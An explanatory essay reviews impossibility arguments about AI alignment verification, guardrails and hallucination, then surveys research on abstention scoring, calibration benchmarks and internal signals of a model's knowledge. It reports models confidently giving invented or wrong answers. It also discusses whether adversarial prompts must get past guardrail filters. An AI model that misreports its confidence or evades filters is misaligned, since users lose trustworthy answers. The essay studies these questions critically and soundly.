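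In a strict sense, halting is decidable for every real computer. A computer with finite memory has finitely many possible states, so without new input it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. Melo and colleagues reply that checking a computer this way takes a much bigger computer, which would need an even bigger one to check it. Their reply makes the question one of how much computing power the check needs, but doesn't show that the check is impossible.

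### What checking would cost

If a model's input is L bits long, a developer could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and have a judge look at every output. Melo and colleagues call this decidable but intractable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token prompts, which is more than the 2⁸⁰ steps they give as an example of a tractable number. There are 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token prompts, and people put whole books in prompts.

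A cleverer method might avoid trying every input for some networks, but probably not for all of them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a proof by Agarwal that deciding whether a feed-forward network satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard. Roughly, a fast method for deciding this would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems for which nobody has found one. This is because a network can encode a logic puzzle with hundreds of yes-or-no variables and buy the ticket to Sydney only when its input is a solution. Proving that this network never buys the ticket means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

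*The Alignment Trap* makes the related claim that verifying safety is coNP-complete, even if developers tolerate a small error. When the answer to a coNP problem is "no", there is always a short proof. Here the proof is a single input on which the model misbehaves, although finding that input may be very hard.

Tolerating errors helps a lot, however, if developers only want to estimate how often a model fails. If they draw 3,000 inputs at random from ordinary use and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This calculation doesn't depend on the model's size. They would need about 3 billion inputs to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a billion, the requirement that *The Alignment Trap* derives. Random sampling also doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the failures, so it can't replace a proof about every input.

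A problem that is hard for networks in general can still be easy for a particular one. *The Alignment Trap* notes that Reluplex, an algorithm for verifying neural networks, has shown promise on specific, bounded problems. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* also accepts that some restricted systems may be easy to verify, and concludes only that a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use is unlikely. That conclusion seems right. A developer might well prove that a booking system never spends more than 200 euros, by putting the limit in the payment code, but proving that it always does what its users intend would first require a formal definition of what they intend.

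### Does Gödel's theorem apply to a language model?

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns formal systems, which derive theorems from axioms by mechanical rules. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Any consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove.

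Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) base a second argument on this theorem in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, an earlier version of the *PNAS Nexus* paper. They contrast general AI with systems limited to Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication and is simple enough to avoid incompleteness. They argue that a more general system will meet true statements it can't prove and will then have to rely on heuristics or outside data, which may make its behaviour unpredictable. They also argue that any controls people impose will be incomplete too.

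A system that can't prove a statement doesn't have to act on it. For example, a program could search for proofs in arithmetic and print only those that pass a mechanical check. Gödel's theorem guarantees that it will miss some truths, but its developer can still prove that it never prints an invalid proof and never does anything other than print proofs.

It's also doubtful that a language model meets the theorem's conditions. In a draft titled *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, the independent researcher Buono (2026) tries to apply a version of Gödel's theorem to AI. Buono treats a model that always picks the most probable next token as an enormous but finite table of rules, each of which replaces one possible context with the same context plus one more token. The model may contradict itself across different prompts, so Buono claims consistency only within a single run. The theorem also requires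 a system that can represent its own rules and express statements about what follows from them. A language model can print such statements, but its rules are implicit in billions of numbers that it can't inspect. Buono concludes that practical language models probably don't meet this condition.

These doubts seem right. A simpler doubt is that a model's outputs aren't theorems. When a model writes that a flight lands at noon, it is producing likely text, and it could produce the opposite if someone worded the question differently.

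Buono then moves the claim from the model alone to a model combined with a verifier such as Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The combination can be expressive enough because Lean is. But the incompleteness then comes from Lean, and would be there no matter who or what wrote the proofs. It means that some mathematical statements have no proof in Lean, which has no bearing on whether the model follows its user's intentions.

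Buono's general proof also wrongly assumes that a computer can always decide derivability (whether a statement has a proof in the system), on the grounds that a computer can list every derivation. Searching the list will find a proof if there is one, but if there isn't, the search may never end. In a consistent system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem, no program can decide which statements have proofs.

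In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) applies Gödel's theorem to a model's guardrails instead of the model. He counts a system as aligned if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks the rest. He claims to show that any set of guardrails will let some adversarial prompts through. His theorem itself is that for any proof checker, there is a truth about unacceptable prompts that the checker can't verify.

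The proof adapts a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It uses the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". If n is a million, the statement is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because there are infinitely many such prompts and only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. A program could go through every possible proof until it found one that established the statement for some prompt, and then print that prompt. This program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would have printed something that no program of up to a million bits can print. A reliable checker can therefore never accept such a proof.

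This limits what anyone can prove about the lengths of programs, but guardrails don't depend on such proofs. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions by recognising what the request is for, without having to find the shortest program that prints it. Vassilev's proof even takes x from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. The theorem would also apply to a filter that blocked every prompt. Such a filter would be useless, but no jailbreak would get past it, so the theorem can't imply that some prompt always gets through.

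Vassilev also gives a version for models that can only read a limited amount of text. Short programs may then be able to print every unacceptable prompt, which would make the sentence about program length false for all those prompts. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't verify the sentence, but the theorem requires a true sentence that the checker fails to verify.

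Vassilev's paper has two more theorems, about reasoning in general, from which he concludes that AI systems, like people, will never be able to prove some truths. This conclusion is much closer to what Chaitin showed, at least for a system that relies on one fixed, reliable checker. But an unprovable truth leads to a false answer only if the system answers anyway. Other diagonal arguments address that possibility.

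## Must a language model sometimes be wrong without knowing it?

A model that doesn't know an answer can avoid giving a false one by saying that it doesn't know, which researchers call abstention. Hallucinations are plausible but false statements produced by a model, and some papers have titles that call them inevitable. Abstention may be a way around the theorems in these papers, but only if the theorem allows a model to abstain and the model can tell when it should.

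### A truth that disagrees with every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function that gives one output for every input, and the truth as another function that gives the one correct output for each input. It counts a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, the model gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

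Their proof resembles Turing's, in which a program does the opposite of what a checker predicts. They number all the models and all the questions, then define the correct answer to each question to be different from the answer given by the model with the same number.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
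| "Truth" | No | Yes | No |

The list of models can be infinite, provided a program could generate it, and it can include every stage of every model's training, so more training doesn't help. Xu and colleagues also show how each model can be wrong about more than one question. If the correct answer to question n differs from the answers given by models 1 through n, then model 3 is wrong about question 3 and every later question.

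However, the proof builds the last row of the table from the models' answers, not from facts about chemistry or flights to Lisbon. If model 1 had answered "no" to question 1, the truth would have been "yes". A program that isn't on the list could get every question right, because the truth in this proof is computable. For every model, there is a possible truth that it would get wrong, but that needn't be the truth about our world.

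*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem by finding a single standard of correctness on which every model fails infinitely often. The halting problem is a natural example. A chatbot that always answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a program will stop must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could correct those by hand and solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

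A model can fail on infinitely many prompts and still fail rarely. Whatever prompts people tend to type, some finite set will account for all but a millionth of their use, and a model could answer every prompt in that set correctly while failing on infinitely many others. The theorem therefore puts no lower limit on how often users see a false answer.

Xu and colleagues define hallucination in a way that means a model can't avoid it by abstaining. If the correct answer is "yes", "I don't know" counts as a hallucination just as "no" does. This is a strange use of the word, since "I don't know" may well be true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reply that anyone could use a calculator and a database of questions and answers to build a system that never hallucinates. It would answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, do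 calculations such as 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else.

### The same problem in different words

No program can solve the halting problem, so failing at it doesn't count much against a language model. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) look for failures on problems that a computer can solve. In one of their examples, a patient called Jen needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, in the shortest possible total time. If the first delivers 1/10 per second and the second delivers 1/2, she should receive only the second, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any split of the dose between the treatments is correct.

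The difficulty comes from how a question can state the rates. Like Turing, Bastounis and colleagues allow a computer program to describe a number by printing approximations to it, to any requested accuracy. The number 1/2 could appear as "1/2" or as a program that prints 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. Questions are equivalent if they describe the same numbers in different ways, and a system reasons consistently if it correctly answers all the equivalent versions of a question.

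Part I of the paradox is that if each problem has only one wording, there is a system that is always right. Suppose the second rate is always 1/2, so the rates tie only when the first is also 1/2. The system can store the wording of that tie. For any other wording, it computes closer and closer approximations until it is clear which rate is higher. Whoever builds the system has to know which wording describes the tie, and a different choice of wordings may need a different system.

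According to Part II, a system that always answers and accepts every wording will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. In a simplified version of the argument, someone with the system's code writes a program for the first rate. The program prints approximations to 1/2 while it simulates the system answering this same question. Once the simulated system has answered, the program chooses the rest of its approximations to make that answer wrong. If the answer was "second treatment only", the approximations settle slightly above 1/2, so Jen should have had the first. If it was anything else, they settle slightly below 1/2.

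In this example the error may hardly matter. A system that compared the rates to thirty decimal places before answering could recommend the wrong treatment only when the two were almost identical, and Jen would then lose too little time to measure. The wording is also artificial. Bastounis and colleagues introduce consistent reasoning with two ways of asking whether Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm, but the theorem doesn't imply that a model must fail on ordinary rewordings like these.

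Bastounis and colleagues can write down a question that the system will fail on, and if the system's code is in MATLAB, the question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than that code. For a language model with 100 gigabytes of parameters, the question could be 100 gigabytes long. They answer that only the code for basic arithmetic counts toward the length, and that this code should be much shorter, but nobody knows how to separate it from the rest of a language model. They also argue that a truly human-like system couldn't limit the length of its input, since a person with a scrollbar can find the last digit of a number of any length. However, a person given a 100-gigabyte program would say they couldn't follow it.

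Part III concerns whether a second system could catch the errors. Bastounis and colleagues prove that checking an answer is strictly harder than solving the problem, even for a checker that can look up a correct solution. The difficulty arises when a problem can have several solutions. Suppose the checker looks up Jen's case and finds "first treatment only", while the system's answer was "second treatment only". The system's answer is also right if the rates are tied, but wrong if they aren't. The checker therefore has to determine whether there is a tie, while the system could sometimes answer correctly without doing so.

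Letting the checker toss coins doesn't help either. If a randomised checker had a better than even chance of being right on every question in a collection, a programmer could turn it into one that is always right on that collection. The new checker would work through the possible coin tosses until more than half of the probability favoured one verdict. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a human-like AI can't be "almost sure" that it is right. It either knows that it is right or has no better than an even chance of telling.

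That conclusion is too strong for confidence in the everyday sense. The theorem concerns a checker that must do better than chance on every question, including questions built from the code of the systems involved. A model can fail on those constructed questions and still be well calibrated on the questions people ask it, which is enough for most uses of confidence.

Part IV, which is closer to Gödel's theorem, states that a system may give a correct answer that neither it nor any other system can justify with a proof. Part V states that a system can accept every wording and never be wrong if it is allowed to answer "I don't know". Within a time limit set by the user, such a system either answers "I know", with a correct answer and a proof, or gives up and answers "I don't know".

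Bastounis and colleagues show that the time limit is necessary. The system can confirm an answer by finding a proof, but no program can always recognise in advance that the search will fail. The system may therefore return "I don't know" when another hour of searching would have produced an answer. In Jen's case, the system eventually finds the answer if the rates differ. If they are tied, it returns "I don't know" however much time it has, even though any answer it could have given would have been right.

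### Birthdays the model never saw

None of these proofs gives an error rate for ordinary questions. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive one for a model that has only been pretrained. They distinguish systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, from arbitrary ones, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rule behind systematic facts, but no rule lets it work out an arbitrary fact that isn't in its training data.

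Their argument uses an estimate that Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If 200 of a birdwatcher's first thousand sightings are of species she has seen only once, about 20% of her future sightings will be of species she hasn't seen yet. The estimate also applies to facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model.

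A model that predicts such text well will give about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has never seen. Only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, and the model has no evidence about which one, so nearly all the birthdays it generates from that 20% will be false. The facts seen once are used only to estimate how many facts the model has never seen, and the model may remember the ones it saw once perfectly well.

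Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". In their version, for birthdays, the hallucination rate is at least

share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with 99% probability, where N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples, a 20% share seen once and a δ of zero, the minimum is 18.0%. They also prove that some calibrated model does almost as well as this, with a rate of at most 20.1%. With only a million examples the minimum drops to 7.7%, because the estimate is less certain.

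The simplest form of the bound that Kalai and Vempala first published is uninformative about birthdays, because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, which for birthdays comes to 300/364, or 0.82. The bound is more useful for statements with many more ways to be wrong, such as who ate what, where and why. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, without one of the regularity assumptions, the error term also grows with the size of the training data until the bound is uninformative.

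#### Generating and judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives the birthday result from a more general one about yes-or-no classification. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and the task is to say which are valid. Any language model can take this test. It counts a statement as valid if the probability it gives that statement is above a threshold, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

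rate of generating errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudging statements) − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ.

In the birthday example, suppose the model recognises every true birthday it has seen and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for everyone else. Each of those dates gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. This means it wrongly rejects the 20% of true statements it hasn't seen. These make up 10% of the test, and doubling that gives 20% again.

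In this example, the probabilities from which the model draws a false birthday also show that it has no information about the date, because no date is much more likely than the others. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point, citing experiments that suggest models can often detect their own hallucinations. They would expect even an ideal, superintelligent model to hallucinate if its only goal were to predict text.

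The general result also covers errors that a model's probabilities don't reveal. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The question contained all the information needed, but the model works with tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than single letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled out the word letter by letter in its reasoning and correctly counted one. A model can be more confident in errors of this kind than in invented birthdays, but better models can avoid them.

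Invented book and article references are a similar case. Publications usually appear many times in the training data, so the theorem does not explain why a model would invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network is less reliable than a database of titles.

#### Calibrated about what?

Everything above depends on δ being small. Calibration here means, roughly, that the model produces each kind of statement about as often as such statements occur in real text, not that its stated confidence matches its success rate. Pretraining pushes models towards this because a miscalibrated model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

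Post-training doesn't aim for this kind of calibration. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it hasn't seen a birthday is badly calibrated in this sense, since people who write about birthdays mostly give a date. Subtracting δ then cancels the lower bound, so the model needn't hallucinate at all. Its stated confidence could still be perfectly calibrated. Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn that their theorem "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

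Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between calibration and hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models to put more probability on facts they had learned well. The models then hallucinated less, as the theorem would suggest. All the leading chatbots have gone through post-training, so the theorem may explain where their hallucinations started, but not why so many remain.

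### What a guess is worth

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. The models gave three different expansions, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". All three were wrong, and no model responded that it didn't know.

They attribute this to developers choosing models by scores on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score an admission of ignorance below an answer that contains hallucinations.

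The remedy is to charge for errors. Choose a threshold t, and give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for an error. The average score for a guess with probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading the same guess scores +0.6. (The 2025 preprint lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

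In April 2026 *Nature* published a revised version of the paper under a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The revision keeps the main theorems and adds the idea of an "open rubric", in which the scoring rule is included in the question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. The revision also adds an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

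The experiment tested whether a score would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, without → with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
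| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced all four models' errors but also lowered their ordinary accuracy. When scoring subtracted a point for each error, the safeguard raised all four scores. Kalai and colleagues used default settings throughout and didn't design the experiment to compare models.

The penalty itself seems to matter more here than announcing it. When Kalai and colleagues applied the same penalty without telling the models, the safeguard still raised every score, and GPT-5's went from 0.05 to 0.28. An open rubric has a clearer advantage when users want different thresholds, because a single model can adapt to each. Real users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that abstains well under an open rubric may still guess in ordinary conversation.

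The proof that guessing maximises an ordinary score is trivial and correct. Whether such scores are the main reason hallucinations persist is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, released GPT-5-mini even though its ordinary accuracy on SimpleQA was lower than the older o4-mini's (16.0% against 20.6%), so accuracy evidently didn't decide everything. GPT-5-mini answered 20.8% of the questions wrongly, and o4-mini 76.8%. If each wrong answer loses one point, GPT-5-mini has the higher average score, at −0.05 against −0.56, but a model that never answered would score 0 and beat both.

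### The price of "I don't know"

Abstention can prevent the errors in all four arguments if one drops Xu and colleagues' rule that "I don't know" counts as an error, but the user gives up much more in some cases than in others.

| Where the errors come from | What makes abstention work | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A truth that disagrees with the model (Xu and colleagues) | Not counting "I don't know" as an error | Answers to questions that hardly anyone asks |
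| Accepting every wording (Bastounis and colleagues) | A time limit on the search for a proof | Ties, close calls and anything without a proof |
| Facts missing from training (Kalai and Vempala) | Recognising which facts are missing | About one lucky guess in 365 |
| Grading that rewards guesses (Kalai and colleagues) | A penalty for errors, and confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones | Correct answers below the threshold |

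A model gives up almost no correct answers by abstaining on birthdays it has never seen, provided it can tell which ones those are. If users ask for 1,000 birthdays and the model has never seen 200 of them, guessing those 200 would produce, on average, about 199.5 false dates and 0.5 correct ones.

Avoiding errors means giving up more correct answers when the model has partial knowledge. Take again the three imaginary models that succeed at the same 12 of 20 tasks, and suppose each error now subtracts 3 points. The calibrated model that can tell the tasks apart answers only the ten promising ones and scores 9 − 3 = 6, but misses three correct answers among the other ten. The overconfident model, whose lowest estimate is 80%, answers everything and scores 12 − 24 = −12. The model that gives 60% to every task never answers, so it scores 0. Under this penalty, a model scores higher if it can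 tell which tasks it is likely to get right and answers only those, but the penalty can't give it that ability.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the diagonal argument and concludes that any model, however large or well trained, will always hallucinate on some questions. It describes an "impossible dilemma" in which refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness" and answering leads to hallucination. But refusing is a good way to avoid hallucinating. Someone who says she doesn't know a stranger's birthday reveals that her knowledge is incomplete, but she says nothing false.

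A system that always abstains never hallucinates, so a theorem can show that controlling hallucination is impossible only if it also requires the system to be useful. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and others, that includes such a requirement. It shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. This limit is more informative than the diagonal argument because it identifies what a cautious model gives up. Failing to produce every true sentence seems a small loss for a chatbot that people consult about birthdays and train times, but it would matter more for a model that people use to find things nobody has written down.

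## Do language models know whether they know an answer?

A penalty for errors helps only if a model can distinguish answers it has from answers it would have to make up. Researchers test for this ability by having models grade their own answers and by looking for signs of it inside the network.

### Models marking their own answers

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested four language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly after pretraining alone. They first used multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability a model assigned to each letter. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. Calibration depended heavily on the format. A model that writes out its answer may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so a low probability for either doesn't necessarily indicate uncertainty.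 When the researchers replaced one of the options with "none of the above", the models became less accurate and less well calibrated.

For open questions, the researchers had a model write an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "true". On trivia, arithmetic, word problems, short Python programs and a test of guessing a passage's last word, the largest model's answers were more accurate when P(True) was above one half. Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging options they were given, because they tend to rate what they have written as plausible. They did better when they were also shown several other answers they had given to the same question.

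The model needed extra training to produce P(IK), the estimate made before any answer exists. The researchers added an output to the model and trained it to predict how often the model's own attempts at a question would be right. After training on trivia alone, this output could still separate the maths, code and story questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities on these subjects were poorly calibrated. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document that answered the question or a useful hint for a maths problem, although the training had included neither.

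In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether models recognise questions that nobody can answer. Their dataset, SelfAware, has 1,032 of these, such as whether we are alone in the universe, and 2,337 similar questions with answers in Wikipedia. They gave the questions to 20 models and used a text-matching program to decide whether each reply expressed uncertainty. They scored models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of uncertain replies that were to unanswerable questions) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that got uncertain replies). GPT-4 scored 75.5% on a sample of 100 questions, while two human volunteers averaged 84.9%. Larger models did better, as did instruction-tuned ones.

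Two volunteers are a weak basis for comparing models with people. The score also counts doubt about an answerable question as a mistake, even when the model doesn't know the answer. GPT-4 got only about 43% of the answerable questions right. If a model with that accuracy expressed doubt about every unanswerable question and every answerable one it would get wrong, its self-knowledge would be perfect, but it would score 61% on the full dataset, well below GPT-4.

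### Reading a model's confidence

Kadavath and colleagues mostly used token probabilities, which pretraining tends to calibrate. They found that RLHF made these probabilities look badly calibrated, but that flattening them all by the same rule (a single temperature adjustment) made them fairly accurate again on several tests. This suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the models' confidence without destroying the information in it. Outsiders often can't use this method on commercial models, because many companies don't reveal the probabilities.

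Anyone can ask a chatbot to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage. Post-training makes models good at following such requests, but it can also reward them for sounding sure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence was often too high, and work by Lin and colleagues in which fine-tuning taught a model to state useful confidence estimates.

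Another method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers mean the same thing. A model that invents a stranger's birthday will probably invent a different one each time. But this method misses mistakes that a model makes consistently. If post-training has made the model's probabilities more extreme, its answers will agree more often whether or not they are right.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a small classifier that uses this activity to predict whether the model knows the answer. Post-training may disturb these internal signals least. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found signals in the pretrained version of Google's Gemma 2 that still affected whether the chat version declined to answer.

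### How well recent models do

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks models to state a probability with each answer to a four-option question. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, answering 82.7% of questions correctly, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, at 0.103. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It rewards both calibration and discrimination, and a model that always said 50% would score 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 was also better calibrated than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy.

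A newer model isn't necessarily better at this. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six laboratories, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. When the evidence was buried, it gave 118 answers with at least 90% confidence, of which about 22 were wrong. It gave only five answers with confidence below 90%, and one of them was right. It had good reason to doubt those five, but it should have doubted many more. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. No model declined to answer, although the scoring gave them no reason to.

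Whether a model declines to answer also seems to depend only partly on its confidence. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from clinical multiple-choice questions, so a careful model should have refused to choose. GPT-4o abstained on 38.2% of them, while the newer GPT-5 abstained on only 19.2%, even though its average stated confidence was lower (69% against 86%).

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, compared 18 models with 36 people on a wider set of abilities. One test gives a model a very hard question and then asks whether it thinks it knows how to solve it. The best model beat the human averages overall, but most models were well behind people on metacognition and self-awareness, the groups of tests that include this one. This test's score can also mislead, because it is the share of questions on which the model's yes or no matches whether it solved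 the question. A model that solves 5% of the questions and always answers "no" therefore scores 95% without distinguishing the questions it can solve from those it can't.

### Is the problem in the question or in the model?

Suppose the woman flying to Lisbon asks when her flight lands, and there are six flights that day. The model should ask which one she means. If she asks how many passengers used the airport in 1987, her question is clear and the model should look up the answer. "I don't know" would be honest in both cases, but she wouldn't know whether to rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

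*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this distinction with UA-Bench, a new benchmark of more than 3,500 questions. Some questions have no definite answer, such as maths problems with a necessary fact removed. Others have one but are very hard, such as olympiad maths or research questions without access to a search engine. A response can give an answer, state that the question has no definite answer, or state that the model is unable to answer it. Both scores below are versions of F1, in per cent, and exclude the answerable questions that the model got right.

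| Model | Flawed questions, knowledge | Own limits, knowledge | Flawed questions, maths | Own limits, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, Thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

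On knowledge questions, all six models were better at recognising flawed questions than at recognising when they didn't know the answer. Results on maths varied far more. The Thinking version of Qwen3-235B, which reasons at length before it answers, never correctly attributed a maths failure to its own limits. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning may teach a model to treat every problem as solvable, so that when it fails to find a solution it attributes the failure to the question. Such a model would ask users to clarify requests that were already clear.

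Their results only partly support their conclusion that thinking often makes this kind of self-knowledge worse. Among five pairs of Qwen3 models, the thinking version had a lower average score on maths each time, but a higher average score on knowledge in four of the five pairs. Models are also hard to compare, because each model's score for recognising its own limits depends on its own failures. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 90% of the maths problems it could have solved, so it had few failures to recognise, and those may have been subtler. The benchmark doesn't include the leading models of autumn 2026.

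### Recognising a name

Ferrando and colleagues looked inside Gemma 2 for the source of its "I don't know" answers. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names responded to "Turquoise Submarine" but not to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The same features separated known from unknown names in all four categories.

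Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to answer questions about. The researchers had found both features in the pretrained model, so chat training seems to have reused an existing way of recognising names.

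Recognising a name and recalling facts about it are separate steps. Gemma 2 assembles the name first, and later attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words) fetch the facts. Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name features reduce the attention these heads pay to the name. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for familiar names suppress a tendency to decline to answer. Declining is Claude's default, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. If the model recognises a name but recalls few facts about it, these features could suppress the default and the model could make up an answer.

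Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested the gap between familiarity and knowledge in four Polish models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each model answered 504 questions about well-known, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. A probe could detect familiarity from the model's activity before the model began its answer, and a probe trained on one kind of name mostly worked on the others, with an average AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. Familiarity was already at the top of the scale in the smallest model, but the reliability of the answers changed differently as models grew. Whether a model recognises a name is therefore a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

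*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gave models questions with a right and a wrong candidate, both scientists. Every model made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. In one setting, GPT's error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. Perhaps a model with a lot of information about a scientist can rule her out more easily.

#### Does the model use the signal?

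Strengthening a feature can change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't rely on that feature in ordinary use. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the Gemma 2 experiment and found that strengthening the unknown-name feature raised abstention on 400 questions from 33% to 79%. But this pushed the feature far beyond any value it took on ordinary questions. When they set it to a high value within its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance.

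They also paired similar questions about known and unknown names and copied the feature's value from one to the other. Copying the unknown-name feature into the questions about known names produced 12% of the natural difference in abstention, and copying the known-name feature produced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. In another experiment, using a common name such as "Battlefield Play4Free" instead of a rare alias such as "BFP4F" raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's whole internal state at that point from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it.

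Broader patterns of activity had larger effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li found a direction, spread over the whole layer, that reproduced 89% of the difference when they added it to questions about known names. Removing it from questions about unknown names eliminated only 7% of the difference, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma 2, adding the direction reproduced 27% of the difference, while removing it eliminated 61%. Both models represent familiarity, and it can affect whether they abstain, but nobody has found a single mechanism that controls the decision.

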